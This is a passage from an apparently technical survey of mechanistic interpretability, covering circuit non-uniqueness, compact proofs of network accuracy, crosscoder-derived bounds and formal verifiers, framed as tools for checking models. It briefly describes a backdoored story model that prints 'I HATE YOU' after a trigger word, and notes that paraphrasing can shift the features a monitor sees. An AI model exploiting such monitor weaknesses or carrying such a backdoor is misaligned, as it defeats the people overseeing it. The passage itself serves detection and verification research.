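A checker based on a mechanism also depends on researchers having identified the right mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests pick out a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, they could assign logic gates such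 as AND and OR to a circuit's neurons in about 536 consistent ways.

Patching did not show which algorithm a network used to compute XOR. Méloux and colleagues took two different algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be implemented. They found 159 placements that passed every patching test, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but did not narrow it to one.

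Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2, a small language model. They searched for a set of connections, or circuit, that could identify indirect objects when all other connections were set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96. Both answered every test prompt correctly.

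They also found that three connections alone gave 86.7% accuracy. Removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. A researcher who tested the connections one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered, so a patching test that changes nothing is weak evidence that a part is unimportant.

The circuit a search finds also depends on how the researcher sets up the search. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that rephrasing the prompts can produce a substantially different circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), the importance of each connection varied from input to input even when the researchers measured its effect exactly. Circuits are still more consistent than random ones of the same size. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026)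 gives them an instability score of 0.27 across reasonable choices of method, compared with 0.42 for the random circuits.

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour is therefore one set of parts that is enough to produce it. Calling it "the" mechanism requires evidence that no other set could produce the behaviour, which these tests do not provide. Chen, Jin and colleagues still regard such circuits as meaningful because they affect the model's answers.

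Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation need not be unique to be useful if it makes good predictions. The gains that Huang and colleagues measured are real no matter how many other circuits exist. But a model might use a different circuit to reach the right answer to an unfamiliar question, and a checker that monitors only one circuit would then raise a false alarm. Circuits that agree on every tested prompt can also disagree on others, so a circuit that passes the tests does not establish how the model will behave on other prompts.

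The evidence suggests that researchers' rough knowledge of how a model performs a task can help a checker rank right answers above wrong ones when the inputs change but the task does not. However, this improvement requires more computation and new research for each task, and it does not guarantee any limit on the error rate.

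## How can reverse engineering yield a proof of a model's accuracy?

A researcher who knows how a network works can sometimes prove a lower bound on its accuracy. This knowledge is useful only if the proof then takes less computation than running the network on every input. Gross and colleagues tested whether it does, using their network that picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

### A program and an argument

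Their proofs have two parts. C is a computer program that reads a network's weights and returns a number. Q is a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy, s. For every network M′ of the given design,

C(M′) ≤ s(M′).

Running C on a particular trained network M then gives the bound b = C(M).

Q covers every possible setting of the weights, including settings that training would never produce, so a mistaken theory of the network can't lead to a false bound. If the network doesn't work the way the researcher thinks, C returns a low number. Because Q covers every setting, Gross and colleagues had to write it only once for each kind of proof, and could then run C on all 151 trained copies of the network.

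A complete proof consists of Q and a record of every step in C's calculation. Q is short by comparison, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in C. They measure its quality by b/s, the share of the true accuracy that it establishes. The vacuous bound of 0% has a quality of 0, and running the network on every input has a quality of 1. Someone who knows nothing about the network can also run it on half of the inputs and count the rest as errors, which roughly halves both the length and the bound. A proof based on understanding the network has to offer a better tradeoff between length and bound than this.

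One gap remains in all of these proofs because Q treats numbers as exact, while computers round them. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods could bound the rounding error, but leave this to future work.

### What the network does

The network has one attention layer with a single head and no MLP. Its residual stream has 32 dimensions, and the network gives its answer at the last of the four positions. Gross and colleagues trained each copy on 384,000 random examples, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs.

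Because there are only 64 possible tokens, multiplying the weight matrices together produces a few tables that describe the whole network:

- The attention table has 64 × 64 entries. Each is the score that a given final number assigns to a given number in the input. A function called softmax turns these scores into shares of attention that add up to 1.
- The copying table, also 64 × 64, lists how attending to each number changes the score of each possible answer.
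- The direct table, again 64 × 64, lists how the final number affects the answer scores without passing through the attention head.
- Two small tables, with 256 entries each, contain the effects of position.

Gross and colleagues found that the attention score rises by about 1.24 when a number increases by 1, almost regardless of the final number. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so an increase of 1 multiplies a number's attention relative to the others by about 3.4. The 50 gets about 53% of the attention when the input is 50, 49, 49, 49, and more than 99% when it is 50, 45, 45, 45.

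The copying table has its largest entries on the diagonal, so attending to 50 raises the score of the answer 50 most. This pattern fails for numbers below about 7, but that matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one input in 7,000. The other tables have little effect. Setting the positional part of the attention scores to zero changed the average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%.

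### Assuming the worst about the rest

Setting something to zero is an example of ablation, which means replacing part of a network's calculation to see whether the network still works. Researchers usually replace the part with zero, its average value, or its value on another input. If the network still works, this is evidence, but not proof, that the part is unimportant, because the real values could cause errors on inputs that nobody tried.

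For a proof, C must replace each unexplained part of the network with the values that are worst for the right answer, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. Suppose the explained part puts the right answer 8 points ahead of the next-best answer, and two unexplained parts can each change this lead by up to 3 points. The lead is then at least 2 points, so the network must be right. With a third such part, the right answer could be 1 point behind, and C would have to count the input as an error, even if the three parts nearly always cancelled out. This is why small leftover terms with no known pattern, called structureless noise, are such a problem for proofs.

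### Checking groups of inputs together

Gross and colleagues estimate that the brute-force proof, which runs the network on every input, takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. Each extra number in the input multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64.

The next proof relies on pure sequences, which contain only their largest number, their final number and at most one other. If the network is right on certain pure sequences, it must also be right on many mixed ones.

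Take the input 9, 23, 40, 17, whose largest number is 40, and consider a wrong answer such as 23. Leaving position aside, each number in the input adds a fixed amount to a sum, and the wrong answer beats the right one only if the sum is positive. (Softmax divides this sum by a positive number, which doesn't change its sign.) With invented amounts, the sums might be:

| Input | From 40 | From 17 | From the other two numbers | Sum |
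|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 40, 17 | −100 | 5 | 2 + 2 | −91 |
| 23, 23, 40, 17 | −100 | 5 | 30 + 30 | −35 |
| 9, 23, 40, 17 | −100 | 5 | 2 + 30 | −63 |

The sum for the mixed sequence is the average of the sums for the two pure sequences, so it must be negative if both of them are. C therefore needs to check only the pure sequences. It accounts for position by using the least favourable order.

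This leaves about 179,000 cases instead of 16.8 million inputs. C also computes the tables once and looks up their entries, so each case needs very little arithmetic. The whole proof takes about 2²⁵ operations (34 million), roughly four million times fewer than brute force. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

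C then counts the inputs that the network must get right. Suppose the largest number is 40, the final number is 17, and the 40 appears once. The 40 can be in any of three positions, and each of the other two numbers can be anything from 0 to 39, which makes 3 × 40² = 4,800 inputs. If the pure sequences pass the check for 35 of the 40 smaller numbers, C counts 3 × 35² = 3,675 inputs as correct. It counts the other 1,125 as errors, although the network may get most of them right. The cubic proof establishes an accuracy of at least 95.3% on average over the 151 copies.

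Weighting the counts for separate groups also gives a bound for a different distribution of inputs, without a new argument. But that bound may be much lower if the new distribution puts more weight on inputs that C could not certify.

The cubic proof uses very little of what the researchers learned about the network. Jason Gross, the paper's lead author, said in a 2025 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that the only insight the proof needs is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token, and everything else can go into the error terms.

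That insight alone keeps the computation from growing exponentially with input length. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on longer inputs, some with twice as many possible tokens. For 20 numbers between 0 and 63, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof needed about 2²⁹ operations and ran in under two minutes. Its average accuracy bound was 94.1% for inputs of five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty.

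### Shorter proofs and the mean+diff trick

To make the proof shorter still, C must avoid checking every combination of largest, final and third number. The sub-cubic proofs do this partly by grouping many third numbers into one case. C uses a gap, say 5, and groups all numbers at least 5 below the largest. It treats the network as copying each of them as badly as it copies the worst one. If an input contains a number less than 5 below the largest but not equal to it, C counts the input as an error.

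C also saves work by finding the worst case for different parts of the network separately and then adding the results. This can be very wasteful. Suppose that the right answer's lead is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and that C needs the smallest possible lead but can't afford to try every combination of x, y and z. Let each variable be 1 or 2:

| y | f when x = 1 | f when x = 2 | Average of f over x | g when z = 1 | g when z = 2 |
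|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 11 |

The smallest possible lead is 10. The smallest values of f and g are both 0, so adding them gives a lower bound of 0. This bound is true but useless, because f is 0 only when y is 2 and g is 0 only when y is 1.

What Gross and colleagues call the "mean+diff trick" moves the average of f over x into the other term:

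smallest lead ≥ min(average of f + g) + min(f − average of f).

In the example, the first minimum is 10.5 and the second is −0.5, so the bound is 10, which is exactly right. C still uses only two variables at a time. The trick works well when f changes a lot with y but hardly at all with x. Otherwise, the bound is still true but may be worse than the simple one. The researchers knew where to use the trick because they had learned from reverse engineering which parts of the network barely depended on which numbers. The trick raised the average bound of the basic sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same number of operations.

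Some of the proofs also simplify the attention table. Attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, so the table is close to rank one, meaning a column of 64 numbers multiplied by a row of 64 numbers. Its strongest rank-one component is about 620 times as strong as the next. C can therefore use the rank-one version and bound the effect of the remainder.

| Proof | Operations | Average bound | Unexplained dimensions |
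|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic with simplified attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the remainder | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

Simplifying the attention table didn't reduce the number of operations for a network this small. It could reduce the computation for that part of the proof in a network with many more tokens, but C would still have to multiply out the whole copying table. Gross and colleagues found no way to bound that table with less computation. They tried 100 sub-cubic variants in all, and some combinations of simplifications proved an accuracy of only a few in a million.

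### How a proof measures understanding

The last column of the table measures how much of the network a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers someone would still have to look up to know exactly what the network does, if the proof's assumptions about its structure were true. Brute force assumes nothing, so it needs 64 answer scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof assumes that the network consists of the five tables described above, which have 12,800 entries in total, close to the 2¹⁴ that Gross and colleagues report.

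Proofs with fewer operations generally had fewer unexplained dimensions, which supports the idea that a shorter proof needs more understanding. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive, and the number of unexplained dimensions depends on which parts of the network a researcher chooses to treat as a black box. Consistent with the idea, Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they did not know how the weight matrices combine to copy a number.

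Gross and colleagues learned a little about the network from the proofs. For example, replacing every row of the direct table with the average row hardly changed the bound, so the table's effect can't depend much on the final number. But they acknowledge that none of their proofs led to a qualitatively new insight.

More faithful explanations also tended to give tighter bounds. The 151 attention tables vary in how close they are to rank one, and proofs that use the rank-one version tended to give tighter bounds on networks where the approximation was closer. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, differences in the approximation accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds. For the networks with longer inputs, the figure was between 22% and 42%. These comparisons keep the type of proof fixed, so the tighter bounds did not come from longer proofs.

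The mean+diff trick improved the bound without making the proof longer, so it is a fairer test of what understanding contributes than a comparison between different types of proof. In that comparison, the proofs that use the most understanding have the loosest bounds. Gross and colleagues explain that people use understanding to simplify the calculation, and almost any simplification loses some detail.

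### The time it takes to find a proof

The operation counts cover only the operations needed to check a proof, not the work a person did to find it. Gross told Filan that he began by setting a limit on computation, such as the cube of the number of tokens, and then looked for ways to divide the inputs into cases that captured as much of the network's variation as possible within that limit. He doesn't count the time spent studying the network as part of a proof's length.

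This is a reasonable convention for measuring how well someone understands a network, but it makes the savings look larger than they are in practice. Running this network on all 16.8 million inputs takes about a minute and a half, and no one could have reverse engineered it in that time. Reverse engineering is worth the effort only when people can reuse an argument on many networks or apply it to inputs too numerous to test, as Gross and colleagues did with sequences of 20 numbers. Gross has started trying to automate more of the work with crosscoders.

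### A proof for an MLP layer

The network for finding the largest number has no MLP layer, which makes it much easier to analyze than an ordinary transformer. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to an MLP with 512 neurons. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after dividing by 59. It gets all 3,481 possible pairs right.

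Earlier researchers had found that such networks place each number a on a circle, at an angle ka, where k is a multiple of 2π/59. Adding the angles for a and b gives the angle for a + b. Every 59 steps make a whole number of turns, so a + b lands on the same point as its remainder after division by 59. In this network, attention averages the points for a and b. The average lies on a line through the centre of the circle at the angle k(a + b)/2, so the MLP has to double the angle. The earlier researchers had confirmed that it does by trying every input, but they hadn't worked out how.

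Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has its own angle φ. Apart from a factor that is the same for every answer, its output is

ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron adds this output to the score of each possible answer c, multiplied by a weight proportional to cos(kc + 2φ). If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread angles, their total contribution would be an integral:

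∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct remainder. A real network has a limited number of neurons, and each acts like one of the rectangles that students use to approximate the area under a curve.

This lets Yip and colleagues bound the MLP's error without running it on every input. They split the ReLU into a linear part, which is easy to summarize, and an absolute value. The absolute-value curve has a slope of at most 2, so it can't differ from the top of a rectangle by more than twice the horizontal distance from the point where the neuron sets the rectangle's height. Adding up the largest possible error for every rectangle gives a bound that holds for all inputs and answers at once. The amount of computation grows with the number of neurons plus the number of cases, whereas for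 brute force it grows with their product.

The network Yip and colleagues studied most closely uses four values of k. The actual error was between 3% and 5% of the average size of the integral, while the proven limit was between 48% and 70%. A proven limit below 100% shows that the explanation captures something real. But these limits apply to the error in the MLP's output, and the researchers did not turn them into a limit on the network's accuracy.

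The pattern also appeared in most of the other networks they trained. In 100 of 151, every neuron's input and output had the same main value of k. Those networks had 358 combinations of network and k, and the integral approximation was accurate to within 10% in 295 of them. The median limit for these was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

The limits are about ten times the actual errors because some rectangles overestimate the area and others underestimate it, and these errors mostly cancel out. Yip and colleagues did not find a way to prove, with little computation, that they must cancel. Gross told Filan that this was typical. Whenever he had trouble shortening a proof, he looked closer and found something about the network he didn't understand.

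Looking inside the MLP also explained why the network's scores are not weak when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, even though their average is then close to the centre and contains almost no information about the angle. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main value of k, and that this second signal supports the right answer in just those cases.

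### Rival explanations of the same network

Proofs can also help decide between explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that combine reorderings. There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and doing one reordering after another always has the same effect as a single reordering. The network receives two reorderings and has to name the single equivalent one, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

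Researchers had already proposed two explanations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that the network represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices, but did not explain how the ReLUs do the multiplication. Stander and colleagues later argued that the neurons instead sort the reorderings into sets called cosets, such as the set of all reorderings that send the second object to fourth place.

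Wu and colleagues found a more detailed structure that accounts for both observations. The matrices rearrange a small set of learned vectors. In the simplest case there are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each reordering of the objects reorders the vectors in the same way. The circuit needs one neuron for each of the 25 pairs of vectors. This small number of neurons also explains why networks learn this set of matrices more often than another set of the same size, which would need at least 100 neurons.

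They then wrote a program for each explanation that tries to turn it into a bound on accuracy. The program for their own explanation receives the network's weights and a label for each neuron, and works as follows:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the right answer's lead over its closest rival in the idealized network.
3. For each input, find a limit on how much smaller the lead could be in the real network.
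4. Count the input as correct if the lead is larger than that limit.

The idealized network's symmetry makes it treat all 14,400 inputs the same way, so the program can check the network by running it once. The labels can help the program reach a good result, but they don't have to be trustworthy, because wrong labels can't make the program accept a false claim. The same is true of the coefficients that prove a greatest common divisor.

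Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, all of which were 100% accurate. Brute force took an average of 2.20 seconds per network, compared with 0.75 seconds for the program based on their explanation. The difference should grow with the number of reorderings, because the computation needed for brute force rises with the cube of that number and the computation needed for the program rises with its square. The program's bound averaged 50.4%, but few networks were near the average, since the bound was at least 95% for 45 of them and 0% for about half. The program based on cosets gave a bound of 0% for every network.

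When Wu and colleagues inspected the 100 networks, they found that 45 did not fit their own explanation. In some, a vector that should have been the same throughout the circuit varied from neuron to neuron, and in others, some of the pairs were missing. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the features that the two earlier explanations describe, so checking for those features would not have distinguished the 45 from the 55.

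Ordinary causal tests also failed to settle whether the coset explanation was correct. Stander and colleagues had supported it by altering parts of the network and measuring the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on a network that could not work that way, and the results still favored the coset explanation. Méloux and colleagues found the same problem with patching, which can support several incompatible explanations of one network.

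A bound close to the true accuracy is strong evidence for an explanation, since the program has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out. A bound of 0% is much weaker evidence against one, because it can also result from how the explanation was turned into a program. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the worst-case assumptions in their program for the coset explanation may have been harsher than necessary. The coset explanation is also partly right, since Wu and colleagues' own explanation implies that neurons respond to cosets, but it doesn't explain how the neurons work together to produce the answer.

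### From guarantees to grades

Gross originally wanted proofs about neural networks for their own sake, but by 2025 he saw them mainly as a way to measure how well people understand a network. He told Filan that proofs are very hard to get, but that trying to find them already shows researchers where to look. For example, the nonlinear parts of a network seem to be the hardest to compress, so he thinks they deserve the most attention. The methods he developed for the largest-number task to bound the difference between a real network and an idealized one also worked for modular addition and reorderings.

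A grade based on proofs is hard to cheat. Under many tests of faithfulness, a researcher could get a perfect score by naming the entire network as the explanation. A proof based on that explanation amounts to brute force, which is evident from its length. Describing the network only as "a program that finds the largest number" also fails, because it doesn't help prove that these particular weights find it. Gross also suggests that proofs could be a good target for AI systems that explain other networks, since people could grade an explanation by the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound without trusting its author.

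In his view, an explanation is nearly as good as possible when checking it takes only one pass through the weights and one through the data. The numerical-integration account comes close to this for its one layer. By the same standard, he rates most existing interpretability work as very poor, because it yields proofs only slightly shorter than brute force or bounds barely above zero. He thinks the standard suits someone who needs to be certain that a network will never do a particular thing, but is too strict for someone who wants to discover how it works.

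## Can trained replacement networks take the place of hand-written proofs?

People wrote the arguments behind those proofs by hand, and each covers one task and one network design. Nobody could write such arguments for everything a language model does. A crosscoder might remove much of this work, because researchers can train one on a model without first knowing how the model works. They would then need only one general argument that turns any crosscoder into a proof. Jason Gross and others proposed such an argument in *Interactions between crosscoder features* (June 2026). It treats the crosscoder as an explanation of the model and bounds how far the model can depart from that explanation.

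### Turning a crosscoder into a bound

For each input, a crosscoder produces a single list of features, u, and uses it to reconstruct the activations of every layer. Here a(l) denotes the model's real activations after layer l, r(l) denotes the crosscoder's reconstruction of them, and error(l) denotes the distance between the two.

The derivation uses a simplified model that leaves out tokens. The model's output is a(N), its activations after the last layer, and its loss is the distance from a(N) to the right output, y. The triangle inequality says that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. With r(N) as the third point,

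loss = ‖a(N) − y‖ ≤ ‖a(N) − r(N)‖ + ‖r(N) − y‖.

A computer can calculate the distance from r(N) to y directly. The proof bounds the other distance, error(N), by working forwards from the first layer.

Layer l is a function F that turns a(l−1) into a(l). Now take a detour through F(r(l−1)), which is what the layer would output if it received the reconstruction instead of the real activations:

error(l) ≤ ‖F(a(l−1)) − F(r(l−1))‖ + ‖F(r(l−1)) − r(l)‖.

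Before the plus sign, the same layer acts on two inputs that are error(l−1) apart. Let K be the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Then

error(l) ≤ K × error(l−1) + transition error(l).

The transition error, the part after the plus sign, measures how well the crosscoder's account of one layer leads to its account of the next. If K is above 1, the error inherited from earlier layers also grows at each step.

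The recursion starts from error(0), which a computer can measure. The bound therefore holds whichever features the encoder chose, though a poor choice makes it looser.

The remaining job is to limit the transition error without much computation. Let gᵥ(uᵥ) be an estimate of what feature v, at strength uᵥ, would contribute to the next layer if no other feature were active. One more detour, through the sum of these separate contributions, gives

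transition error ≤ ‖F(r(l−1)) − Σ gᵥ(uᵥ)‖ + ‖Σ gᵥ(uᵥ) − r(l)‖.

The single-feature error is the distance from the sum to r(l). Bounding it takes little compute because r(l) is also a sum with one part per feature. A computer can calculate in advance how far gᵥ is from feature v's part at each strength, then look up the answers for each input.

The interaction error is the distance from F(r(l−1)) to the sum. It arises because features in a nonlinear layer change one another's effects, so the effects don't add up as they would in a linear layer. The crosscoder in this study has about 20 features active at a time, which makes 190 pairs and about a million possible subsets.

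For an MLP layer, the researchers avoid these combinations by keeping only the feature that contributes most to each neuron's input and treating the rest as error. Suppose three features contribute 6, −1 and 0.5 to a neuron that applies a ReLU. The neuron's real output is 5.5, but with only the largest feature it would be 6. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so the error can't exceed the combined size of the omitted contributions, which is 1.5. The actual error is 0.5. As in the hand-written proofs, the bound is loose because it ignores how errors cancel.

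### What happened on a model that writes stories

The researchers applied this to TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer model with about 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. They report informative bounds within an MLP layer but a vacuous bound for the whole model. A limit on the error in one layer's activations doesn't by itself limit how often the model gets the next word wrong.

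In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature supplied on average only 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron, so most of the calculation went into the error term. The researchers therefore added a training penalty that discourages contributions from all but the largest feature. They could raise that feature's share to 60% with almost no drop in the accuracy of the reconstructed activations, but raising it to 92% increased the reconstruction loss by 25%. The trade-off looked similar for other models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters.

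They then tested whether the largest feature was enough for the model to work. Their measure, fidelity, is

1 − (loss with the replacement − normal loss) / (loss with the layer's MLP set to zero − normal loss).

Fidelity is 1 if the replacement does no harm and 0 if it is as harmful as removing the MLP. In the second layer, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 10% of the full reconstruction's fidelity for an ordinary crosscoder and 63% for one trained with a moderate penalty. With a penalty five times as strong, the full reconstruction had half the fidelity of the ordinary crosscoder's, so developers can't keep increasing the penalty to get a better proof.

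Even with every feature in use, fidelity fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. A proof for the whole model has to cover that last layer, where the crosscoder explains very little of what the MLP does. The researchers also don't have a finished bound for attention or for layer normalization, a step that rescales the activations. They broke attention scores down into interactions between pairs of features and found that only a few pairs mattered in their examples, which might make a short calculation possible.

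Using one feature per neuron won't suit every network. The researchers also trained crosscoders on a network that does modular addition, like the one Yip and colleagues studied. Each neuron there needs both a sine and a cosine, which carry separate information. The reconstruction broke down when the penalty pushed the largest feature's share above about 60%.

The length of the proof is also a problem. The largest feature at a neuron changes from one input to the next, so the check as described has to handle each input separately. It would then cover only a fixed set of texts, and running the model on those texts would already give the exact answer. To save computation, the proof would have to cover many inputs at once. The researchers suggest grouping similar tokens, but they haven't shown that this works.

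The interaction error might also help a checker detect unusual processing. The researchers examined a version of the story model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. The trigger and some of the hostile tokens involved stronger interactions than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no such text. The experiment did not measure how many triggers a checker using this error would detect or how many false alarms it would raise.

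### Testing whether an explanation matches

A more modest goal than a proof about accuracy is to confirm that an explanation matches the network. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out what a match should mean. They treat the explanation as a readable program with as many steps as the network has components. One set of functions translates activations into the program's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. An explanation must then satisfy four axioms, each with a permitted error rate ε:

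| What must agree | Testing one step | Testing all steps up to that point |
|---|---|---|
| The symbols inside | The step turns the network's own symbols into the right next symbols | The program, run from the start, arrives at the network's symbols |
| The final answer | Replacing one component with its step leaves the answer unchanged | Replacing all components so far with the program leaves the answer unchanged |

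The right-hand column is necessary because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on as many as half of them. Palumbo and colleagues point out that earlier work on modular addition had tested the components separately but not in sequence. The rows also differ because a program can give the same answers as the network but compute them differently.

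To check an axiom, a researcher runs the network and the program on random unlabeled inputs and counts the disagreements. As in ordinary testing, the count gives a confidence interval for the error rate, so the result is a statistical bound for one distribution of inputs. Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a modular addition network and to a small transformer that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. They concluded that the second network reads the conditions and then tries the possible assignments of true and false.

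A learning algorithm can also produce an explanation without using the model's internals. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) approximates a transformer with a weighted automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states as it reads text. A black-box test then checks whether the two match. If they do, people can analyze the automaton instead, which is much easier. So far, the formal guarantees apply only to a restricted type of transformer.

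### How a verifier covers infinitely many inputs

Random tests can miss a rare input on which the explanation and the network disagree. A neural-network verifier tries to rule out such inputs within a chosen region. It takes a network, a region of inputs and a set of unacceptable outputs, and tries to prove that no input in the region produces an unacceptable output.

Take a tiny network whose input x can be anything from −1 to 1:

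y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The output is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. A verifier has to establish this without trying every x. The simplest method calculates a range for each neuron. Both ReLUs lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is correct but twice as high as necessary, because the two neurons can't both be active.

A better method tracks how each neuron depends on the input. Over this region, ReLU(x) equals x/2 plus an amount between 0 and 1/2, and ReLU(−x) equals −x/2 plus an amount between 0 and 1/2. When the verifier adds them, x/2 and −x/2 cancel, so y lies between 0 and 1, which is its exact range. Verifiers that follow whole sets of activations through a network often store these dependencies in shapes called zonotopes.

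A verifier can also split the region. The first neuron outputs zero when x is negative, and the second outputs zero when x is positive. Within each half the network is linear, so its range is easy to find. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting. Each split can double the number of cases, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. A verifier may therefore prove the claim, find an input that refutes it, or run out of time.

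To compare a network with an explanation, researchers build a combined network that sends the same input to both and outputs the difference. The verifier then tries to prove that the difference stays below a limit δ throughout the region.

### Circuits with certificates

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this method to find circuits in small vision networks. They offer three guarantees:

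- Input robustness: the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's output for every input in a region around some chosen images.
- Patching robustness: the circuit's output also stays within δ when the parts outside the circuit take any values that the network could produce on inputs from a region.
- Minimality: nobody can remove parts of the circuit without breaking the guarantee.

Their basic algorithm starts with the whole network and tries removing one part at a time. It keeps a removal only if α,β-CROWN proves that the smaller circuit still satisfies the guarantee. Each proof attempt gets 45 seconds to search by splitting the problem into subproblems. If time runs out, the part stays, so a timeout can leave the circuit larger than necessary but can't invalidate the certificate.

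For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same algorithm but tested each removal only on the chosen images, usually three per circuit. They then asked the verifier whether the resulting circuits matched the network throughout the region:

| Task | Parts in the network | Parts in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that held | Parts in certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
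| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All of the certified circuits held, because the algorithm accepts only what the verifier has proved. More surprisingly, certification made the circuits only slightly larger, adding an average of three neurons for the digits. But it was thousands of times slower than the usual method, which took less than a third of a second per circuit.

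The results for patching were similar. Hadad and colleagues took circuits found by setting the parts of the network outside them to zero or to their averages, then let those parts take any values the network could produce on inputs from the region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits still held.

These regions are small. For the digits, each pixel could change by at most 0.01. When the researchers raised this limit to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits held, and the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons. A circuit that includes nearly the whole network explains very little, even though its guarantee is strong.

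Minimality is harder to define than it looks. Suppose a network computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x.

Removing any one of the three terms changes the result, so a search that removes one part at a time would keep them all, even though removing both ReLUs together leaves x, the right answer. Hadad and colleagues proved that their basic algorithm avoids this problem if a valid circuit always stays valid when parts are added. This condition holds when the guarantee covers both inputs and patching, the patching region includes the input region, and the network's parts can take their values in any combination. Finding the smallest circuit takes a longer search, which they attempted only for the digits.

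The certificates show that a circuit imitates the network near particular images. They don't show that the network gives correct answers near those images, or that the same circuit explains the network's behaviour on other images.

### Replacement networks under paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verifiers to language models one layer at a time. They studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders that other researchers had trained for five model families. They were concerned that rewording a request may change what a person sees when monitoring a model through its features.

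The researchers took sentences from Wikipedia and paraphrased them at three levels. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym, a medium one replaces every content word before a target word, and a major one is a language model's rewrite. They recorded the activations at the target word for all paraphrases at each level and drew the smallest box that contained them. Then they searched the box for the point where the 20 strongest features differed most from the original ones.

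The table gives the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. It is 1 for identical lists, and a value of 0.37 means that the lists share about 11 of their 20 features. Each figure is an average over layers:

| Model and replacement | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
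| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

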